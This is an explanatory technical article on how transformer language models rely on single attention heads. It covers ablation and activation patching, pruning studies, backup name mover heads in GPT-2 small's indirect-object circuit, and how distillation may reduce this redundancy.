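# Redundant and backup attention heads in transformers, and how distillation changes reliance on single heads

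## What does it mean for a transformer to rely on an attention head?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its attention heads carry information between tokens. A small model has over a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Researchers who switch off a single head often find that the model performs almost as well as before. Sometimes the head did nothing for the task, and sometimes other heads do the same work or take it over. Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", may reduce this spare capacity, since recent studies report that students depend more heavily on fewer heads. To evaluate that finding, we need to define what it means for a model to depend on a head and decide how to measure it.

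### From a head to a prediction

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have often studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The label L9H1 means head 1 of layer 9, with both layers and heads counted from 0.

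At position $i$, a head first works out how much to take from each position $j$ that it can see (its own and the earlier ones). It does so by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$, and the result is a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then reads a "value" from each position, mixes the values by those weights and writes the mixture back into the residual stream at position $i$:

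$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies, since the first depends on $A$ and the second on $W_O W_V$. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

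After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes out this sum and notes that it is exactly linear as long as the rescaling factor stays fixed. We can therefore calculate how much of a logit came from one head.

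The usual yardstick is the logit difference. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The logit difference is the model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so

$$\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})}$$

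and a logit difference of $x$ makes the correct token $e^x$ times as likely as the wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type and found a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, though it gave that name a probability of only 49% on average, because plenty of words other than the two names can follow "gave a drink to".

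Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference reflects what the network does more closely than the probability does. A head that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the probability was beforehand. The logit difference also leaves out components that favour both names equally. However, it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell rather than because the right answer's logit rose.

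### Removing a head

In an ablation study, a model relies on a head to the extent that its performance falls when the head goes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this way of thinking to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Hume stated and the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973: an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, express the change after ablation as a percentage of the intact model's logit difference. With the sign turned round, so that a loss comes out positive, this is the relative drop:

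$$\text{relative drop} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{intact}} - \text{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{intact}}|}$$

A fall in the logit difference from 4 to 2 is a drop of 50%, but it cuts the odds of the right name over the wrong one from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1. After a drop of more than 100%, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

"Removing" a head means replacing its output with something else, and researchers disagree about what the something else should be.

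Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, which is the simplest choice but a rather arbitrary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. McGrath and colleagues add that zeros usually put a network in a state that never occurred in training.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If the head copies names, for example, the average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. The choice of texts therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have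 preserved the clue that one of the names occurs twice.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on another input. Each replacement is therefore a vector the model produces in normal use. A single replacement can still give a misleading result, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts.

A head that always writes the same helpful constant would look important under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. Percentages from studies that use different ablation methods are therefore hard to compare.

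Activation patching is the general technique of which resample ablation is one case. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first feeds the model a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the output of every component. The second feeds it a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's output with the stored clean one. If the patched model now leans towards "Paris", that component carried relevant information. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

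$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean outputs into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted outputs into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither of two heads is necessary if either one alone would be enough for the behaviour.

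### Direct and total effect

A head can affect the prediction by two routes. Its output contributes directly to the logits through the residual stream, and it also changes the inputs to later heads and MLPs, which changes their outputs. The direct effect includes only the first route. It is the amount the head's output adds to the logit difference when every other component is held at its normal output. The total effect of ablating the head is the full change in the model's output after every later component has recomputed its own output without the head.

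A head's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. A head that writes at an earlier position, such as the second "John", has no direct effect on the prediction at the end of the sentence, because a later head must first carry its information there, but its total effect may still be large. Conversely, a head may contribute a lot directly to the right answer, yet removing it may do little damage. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals an input $u$. Suppose $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and switches to $u$ when $x$ is disturbed. Setting $x$ to zero then leaves $y$ at $u$. This is self-repair, in which later components make up for what the ablated one lost. Now suppose instead that $f = -x$, so that a later component always erases what $x$ writes. Setting $x$ to zero again changes nothing, because $y$ was already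 0. A counterweight like this opposes $x$ even in the intact model, whereas self-repair begins only when $x$ is disturbed.

Wang and colleagues include both the residual path and paths through MLPs that avoid other attention heads in a head's "direct effect." McGrath and colleagues include only the residual path, so the two measures can differ for the same head.

### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An ordinary training example shows only which answer is correct. A trained teacher's output provides more information because it also assigns different probabilities to the wrong answers. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". These ratios contain much of what the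 teacher learned about which things are similar, but the probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training.

The remedy is to soften the probabilities. With $z_i(x)$ as the logit for token $i$ on input $x$, one divides all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i^T(x) = \frac{\exp(z_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature shrinks every logit difference by the same factor, so that a difference of 4, worth odds of 55 to 1, comes down to about 7 to 1 at $T = 2$ and under 3 to 1 at $T = 4$. Training then adjusts the student to bring its softened distribution $p_s^T$ close to the teacher's, $p_t^T$. In the form that Haskins and Adams give, the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the training inputs:

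$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_t^T(x) \,\|\, p_s^T(x)\big)\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Hinton and colleagues state the loss as a cross-entropy instead, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that doesn't depend on the student, so both losses give the student the same gradients. Teacher and student use the same temperature during training, and the student runs at $T = 1$ afterwards. Developers often add a second term that rewards the correct answer. Since softening scales the gradients from the teacher's term by $1/T^2$, they multiply that term by $T^2$ to keep the two terms balanced.

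This loss compares only the outputs of the student and teacher, so it doesn't specify how the student computes its answer or how many heads it uses. Some developers add terms for internal states.

### Duplicate, backup and idle heads

That leaves several possibilities, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model completes the sentence about Mary and John with a logit difference of 4. The example covers four ways its heads might be involved. Heads are removed by zero ablation, and the percentages are relative drops.

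| Arrangement in the intact model | Remove one head | Remove the other | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates, each adding 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A primary head adding 4, and a backup that adds 3 only once the primary is gone | primary: 25% | backup: 0% | 100% |
| A single head adding 4, with no backup | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| An idle head that adds nothing in any condition, while other heads supply the 4 | idle head: 0% | n/a | n/a |

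In the first three arrangements, the intact outputs can be identical. A teacher with two duplicates and a student with one head adding 4 would then match perfectly on the distillation loss, even though the student loses the whole contribution if its head fails and the teacher loses only half if one duplicate fails. A student without a backup can also match a teacher that has one, because the backup contributes nothing to the outputs the student learns from. But GPT-2 small has backup heads even though ordinary training on text also scores only outputs, so this doesn't establish that distillation removes backups.

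Single ablations give a poor picture of the primary and its backup. The primary supplies the entire logit difference, yet its removal costs only 25%, half as much as the loss of a duplicate that supplies 2. Measuring the direct effect corrects this error, because the primary's own write comes to 4 whether or not anything stands behind it. It does nothing for the backup, whose direct effect in the intact model is 0, exactly like that of the idle head. Both are dispensable heads in the sense that removing either changes nothing, but for opposite reasons, and anyone who prunes both on that evidence has also removed the primary's insurance. (The idle head, for its part, is idle only on this task. It may be indispensable for another.)

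A coarser measure, which scores only whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John", detects even less. Removing one duplicate leaves a difference of 2 and a correct answer, so each duplicate seems to contribute nothing. Mueller calls this overdetermination. When several causes act at once and each would be enough on its own, removing them one by one reveals none of them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that a head's importance depends on which other heads are present.

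Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that scores based on single heads can fail to distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one. The proof covers any score based only on a head's activation in the intact model, the output's sensitivity to that head, and the effect of ablating it alone. They construct a case in which a backup and an irrelevant head match on all three, so every such score must rank them equally. The backup in their construction is completely dormant in the intact model. A real backup may be detectable because it contributes a little there, but a smaller contribution is harder to detect.

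They address this by measuring the effect of removing each head twice, once with the primary in place and once without it, and calculating the increase. In the example, removing the backup lowers the logit difference by 0 when the primary is present and by 3 when it is absent, an increase of 3. The increase is 0 for the idle head and also for a duplicate, whose removal lowers the logit difference by 2 either way, so the comparison distinguishes backups from both. (Their actual score uses changes across the whole output distribution rather than one logit difference.) This method requires knowing which heads are the primaries. Otherwise, one would have to try combinations of heads, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

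## How many heads can be removed without harm?

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so pruning many heads at once requires a shortcut for choosing them. Two groups published such shortcuts in May 2019. Both concluded that many heads in trained models are unnecessary, but their numbers are hard to compare because one group retrained the remaining weights and the other did not.

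### Two experiments from 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied two trained models. The first translates English into French, using an encoder to read the English sentence and a decoder to write the French one. It has 96 heads inside the encoder (6 layers of 16), 96 inside the decoder, and 96 that carry information from the encoder to the decoder. The second is BERT, a 2018 model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

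Michel et al. (2019) first removed heads from a translation model one at a time by zero ablation. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05, and removing any single encoder head lowered the score by at most 0.53 points. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for 4 of those 8 the score rose.

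To remove many heads together, they ranked them by a gradient-based importance score. Imagine multiplying the output of head $h$ by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\xi_h$, or how fast the error would change if one turned the head down slightly. The score is the average size of that slope over texts $x$:

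$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Extending the slope linearly from $\xi_h = 1$ to $\xi_h = 0$ gives a rough estimate of how much removing the head would change the loss. One forward and one backward pass per text give this estimate for every head, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. Taking the absolute value prevents the score of a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others from averaging out to zero. However, a head that reliably does harm also gets a high score, so the method tends to keep it. Michel and colleagues then normalised the scores within each layer and removed heads in order of increasing score, 10% of the total at a time, without retraining.

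The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance noticeably suffered. Removing more heads caused a sharp drop. The limit also varied by task. When BERT was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews instead, it could lose up to 60% of its heads.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share. Their main model translates English into Russian and has 48 encoder heads. Instead of ranking the heads, they let training decide which to drop:

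1. They took the fully trained model and multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$, a single number that doesn't depend on the sentence.
2. They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the sum of the probabilities of being open.
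3. They continued training on translation with this penalty added:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

4. Almost every gate ended up either open or closed, and they deleted the heads behind the closed ones. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

During this training they adjusted the encoder's weights along with the gates and froze the decoder so that it couldn't compensate for the deleted heads. Deleting 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, deleting 44 of the 48 lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. When they put gates on all three types of attention and didn't freeze the decoder, deleting 86 of 144 heads lowered the score by 0.24 BLEU.

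Most of the last heads to be removed had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. But as retraining continued with fewer heads, the remaining ones took on new functions, and some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax too. So we can conclude only that an encoder can learn to manage with 10 heads if it starts with 48, not that 79% of the encoder heads were doing nothing useful in the original model. Starting with more heads seems to help. When Voita and colleagues trained the smallest version of their pruned model from scratch, with the same 26 heads in the same layers, it scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned one.

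### Current language models

More recent studies mostly leave the remaining weights unchanged, and in some of them pruning improves the model's predictions. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, recorded the change in perplexity, and then deleted the 20 that mattered least. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, learned an on-off gate for every head in three larger models, penalizing open gates and any rise in the loss. In every case, the model did better on the test text after the deletions, but much worse when the same number of heads were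 deleted at random.

| Study | Model | Heads deleted | Perplexity before | After | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | GPT-2 small | 20 of 144 | 43.52 | 41.46 | 152.10 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

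I would not read this as proof that 61% of GPT-2-XL's heads are useless.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the gates on one part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on another part, so the gates may have tuned a general model to Wikipedia. Pruning also reduced memorization: given the first 16 tokens, GPT-2-XL could reproduce 5,590 passages from its training data before pruning but only 315 afterwards. Choosing the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, produced a smaller and different set of removable heads. Thornton's evaluation text was only eight passages, and the same 20 deletions lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points on three classification tasks.

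Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found a much lower figure. Across 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, they could zero about 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input. Permanently deleting a fixed 12% is a stricter test, because a head that is inactive on one question may be active on the next.

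### Why a removable head may not be redundant

A head is redundant if other heads do the same work or could take it over. Pruning only shows that removing the head does little harm on a particular test, which can also happen for reasons other than redundancy.

A head that can be removed without harm on one task may matter for another. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of four Llama 3 models and fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. They counted a head as helpful if its gate stayed open both times, harmful if it stayed closed both times, and irrelevant to the task if it opened or closed with the pressure. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to questions of syntax and 65% to commonsense questions, but only 39% to mathematics. Pruning based on the first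 two tasks could easily delete heads that matter for mathematics.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Within a single task, a head's importance seems to carry over better across domains. When Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on text from other domains, the effects had a correlation above 0.5 with those on the original test set.

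The head may also be idle. Its attention weights must sum to 1, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ablated single heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token hardly affected MMLU accuracy.

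However, attention to the first token is an imperfect sign that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove fewer than 5% of heads on average when they selected heads this way, compared with 12% when they used their other measures. For most models, the best of these measures was the size of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer. This makes sense because a head can attend to the first token and still write a substantial output, or spread its attention widely and write very little.

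Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that these collapsed heads are dormant rather than redundant. In BLOOM-1b7, an open model, 36% of the 384 heads put most of their attention on the first token. Schallon gave such heads new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero so they added nothing at first, and trained them with the rest of the model frozen. After two rounds, 379 heads counted as healthy, up from 242. None of the collapsed heads recovered when they were trained without being randomised first.

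But "healthy" mainly means that a head puts no more than half of its attention on the first token. It is less clear whether the revived heads do anything useful. Perplexity on 12 test prompts worsened from 21.45 to 28.76. A version trained on ordinary web text did improve on other text from the same collection (from 32.42 to 29.30), but fine-tuning on web text could have that effect whichever heads did the learning. The proposed cause is also doubtful. Schallon blames BLOOM's position scheme, which penalises attention to distant tokens, for imposing the steepest penalties on the heads that collapse. However, the slopes listed in the paper's appendix are gentlest for those heads. Schallon also repaired only one model. Still, the distinction is fair, because deleting a collapsed head does little harm only in the sense that the head contributes little now, whatever it could learn to do.

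Some heads can be removed because they hurt performance, at least on the test in question, like the four encoder heads whose removal raised the BLEU score. One possible reason, suggested by a toy model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), is that heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones, which makes the attention noisy.

Finally, duplicate or backup heads may cover for the missing head. Nam and colleagues have indirect evidence that several sets of heads can do the same job. They repeated their fits from 10 random starting points, and 84% of heads helped or harmed in at least one fit. But for syntax and commonsense, fewer than 5% of heads in most of the models helped in all 10. If a head is necessary in one fit but dispensable in another, other heads are presumably doing its job in the second.

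### Removing one head and removing many

Let $\Delta(a)$ be the performance lost by removing head $a$ alone, and $\Delta(a,b)$ the performance lost by removing heads $a$ and $b$ together. The difference between the joint loss and the two separate losses is their interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

For the primary head and its backup in the earlier example, the interaction is 100 − 25 − 0 = 75 percentage points. The interaction can also be negative. Suppose one head finds a name and a second head copies it. Removing either head prevents the copying and causes a 100% loss. Removing both causes the same loss, so the sum of the separate effects overstates the pair's contribution. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) makes a related criticism of early pruning methods, which scored heads in isolation and so could not account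 for overlap between them.

Even if heads don't interact, the small losses from removing each one add up. A test set may be too small to detect a loss of 0.1 BLEU, but 50 such losses come to 5 BLEU. So even if most heads can be removed individually without detectable harm, removing them all together may still hurt performance.

Michel and colleagues found that most layers of their translation model could manage with one head, but reducing the last layer of encoder-to-decoder attention from 16 heads to its best single one lowered BLEU by 13.56 points, more than a third of the total. They also found that pruning heads in order of their measured single-removal effects worked less well than using the gradient score. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sok and colleagues could ablate any one of the heads with high first-token attention with almost no loss in performance. When they removed the highest-scoring heads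 together, at a pruning ratio of 25%, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4% and perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. At a ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B lost only 0.3 points on MMLU, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the pruning ratio.

Removing many heads also changes how the remaining ones behave, since they read from a residual stream that now lacks the others' output. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is zero when a head attends to a single token and grows as its attention spreads. On memorised passages, the entropies of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads summed to 1,528 before pruning. After pruning, the entropies of the 471 remaining heads summed to 1,664. Because entropy can't be negative, those 471 heads must have spread their attention more widely overall than before. Their importance may also have changed, so a ranking made before pruning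 can become outdated during pruning. One remedy is to measure perplexity again between rounds of deletion, as in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026). That method deletes heads in groups, because in many current models several heads share the same keys and values.

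## What takes over when the heads that do a task are removed?

Finding the heads that make up for a missing one is easier on a task whose heads researchers have already identified. The best-documented example is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this and found the backup heads by accident. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues returned to the same heads and measured how much of the work each group takes over. Researchers have since run the task on DistilGPT2, a student distilled from GPT-2 small, so the details also matter for comparing teacher and student.

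### The circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions two people, then repeats one of them (the subject), who gives something to the other (the indirect object). A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and write down the one that is left. GPT-2 small does roughly this with a circuit of 26 heads. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

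1. At "went", the previous token heads (L2H2 and L4H11) attend to the "John" just before it and add to the residual stream that this token follows "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads (L0H1, L3H0 and, less clearly, L0H10) attend to the first "John". Their output marks the name as a repeat and carries the position of its first occurrence.
3. Also at the second "John", the induction heads (L5H5, L6H9 and, less clearly, L5H8 and L5H9) use the information from step 1 to attend to "went". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated phrase, by predicting that whatever followed a word last time will follow it again. Here their output is a second sign that "John" is a repeat.
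4. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, with S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up these signals. Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
5. The name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), also at "to", put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. They copy the name to the output, which raises its logit.
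6. The negative name mover heads (L10H7 and L11H10) attend to "Mary" as well, but they lower its logit.

The remaining eight heads are the backups.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, using path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only through paths that avoid other heads, so the change in the logit difference measured the head's direct effect. Replacing any of the three name movers lowered the logit difference sharply, and replacing either negative name mover raised it. They then looked for the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and continued tracing backwards in this way to the start.

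They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. They passed the model's internal representation of a name through a name mover's value and output matrices and ranked the resulting tokens. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A later method from *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, also identified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

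The S-inhibition heads' signal is mostly about position. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, and to −0.99 when it had the same names but with "Mary" and the first "John" swapped, which means "John" now had the higher logit. The name movers therefore depend heavily on earlier heads, and a head that replaces them at the end of the circuit can use the same signals.

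The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why by examining how one of them, L10H7, behaves on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for about 77% of L10H7's effect on the model's output across a large sample of web text. In IOI the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it too, though not enough to change the model's first choice.

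### How Wang and colleagues discovered the backups

Most steps in the circuit involve several similar heads. To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found, all at once, by mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Some heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also suppressed the right answer less, and L10H7 now promoted it. They named eight of the newly important heads backup name movers: L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2 and L11H9.

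The count of eight backup heads depends on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues kept every head that didn't already belong to another class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The eight also behave differently from one another in the intact model. Only L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 act like weaker name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 prefers the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second one.

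McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the compensation comes from each kind of head. They recorded what every later head contributed to the logit difference before and after the removal of the name movers, and added up the changes. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total. They and the backups respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| | When the name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
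|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | attends more to "Mary" | lowers its logit | attends less, so suppresses less |
| Backup name mover | attends less to "Mary" | raises its logit | attends more, so copies more |

Both changes raise the logit difference, so an experiment that looks only at the model's final answer can't distinguish them.

The usual test of a circuit doesn't reveal the backups either. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their 26 heads and got a logit difference within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1. They added a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results, which should be similar if the circuit is complete. For some sets of heads, the results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.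 So even the full 26-head circuit leaves out something important about how GPT-2 small responds to losing heads.

### How much the backups take over

Gong and colleagues removed the same three name movers by zero ablation, on four random samples of 96 IOI sentences. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a relative drop of 11%. This is about twice the drop that Wang and colleagues reported, but the sentences and the ablation method were different. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

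| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

When the name movers were removed, the other heads made up for about 90% of their contribution, but slightly more than half of that recovery came from the 133 heads outside the eight backups. Those 133 include the two negative name movers, so this fits reasonably well with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to the negative name movers.

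L10H6 is one of the eight backup heads. In the intact model, it already puts 29% of its attention on the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. When the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stays near zero. This gain of 0.14 is about average for the backups and small next to the 2.52 that the name movers supplied, so no single backup replaces them.

To see how much the model depends on the two groups together, Gong and colleagues compared separate and joint removals:

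| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed one at a time | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. For a random set of 11 heads, the two figures are about the same. The interaction, as defined earlier, between the name movers as a group and the backups as a group is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. With all 11 heads removed, the model still keeps about half of the logit difference and gets 71% of the sentences right, so other components can evidently do part of the task.

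Backup heads respond gradually as the primary heads weaken, rather than switching on only when they fail. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in four equal steps instead of removing them outright, the average damage from ablating a backup rose almost in a straight line, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

A straight line is what Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, would predict. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of the signal that an upstream component carries, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measure what a later component $r$ contributes to the answer:

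$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later component contributes more as the upstream signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach ten heads of the IOI circuit. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. They call such components counterweights and conclude that no head switches on after an ablation, because the ablation only releases existing opposition.

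For the IOI heads, this disagreement is partly about terminology. A head with a negative slope may make the right answer less likely in the intact model, or it may be a backup head that already attends less to "Mary" because of the name movers, as McDougall and colleagues describe.

### A score for finding backups

To find backups, Gong and colleagues turn the comparison described earlier, of a head's ablation effect with and without the primaries, into a score they call conditional co-ablation. Let $S$ be the set of primaries and $u$ the head under test. Write $z_0$ for the intact model's logits and $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set of heads $M$. The two effects are

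$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in size from the first to the second:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Each $\delta z$ is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary, so it has to be boiled down to a single number. The measure $\mathcal{E}$ does this by taking the variance of the changes, weighted by the probabilities $p_i$ that the intact model gives to the tokens, and averaging over the test sentences:

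$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

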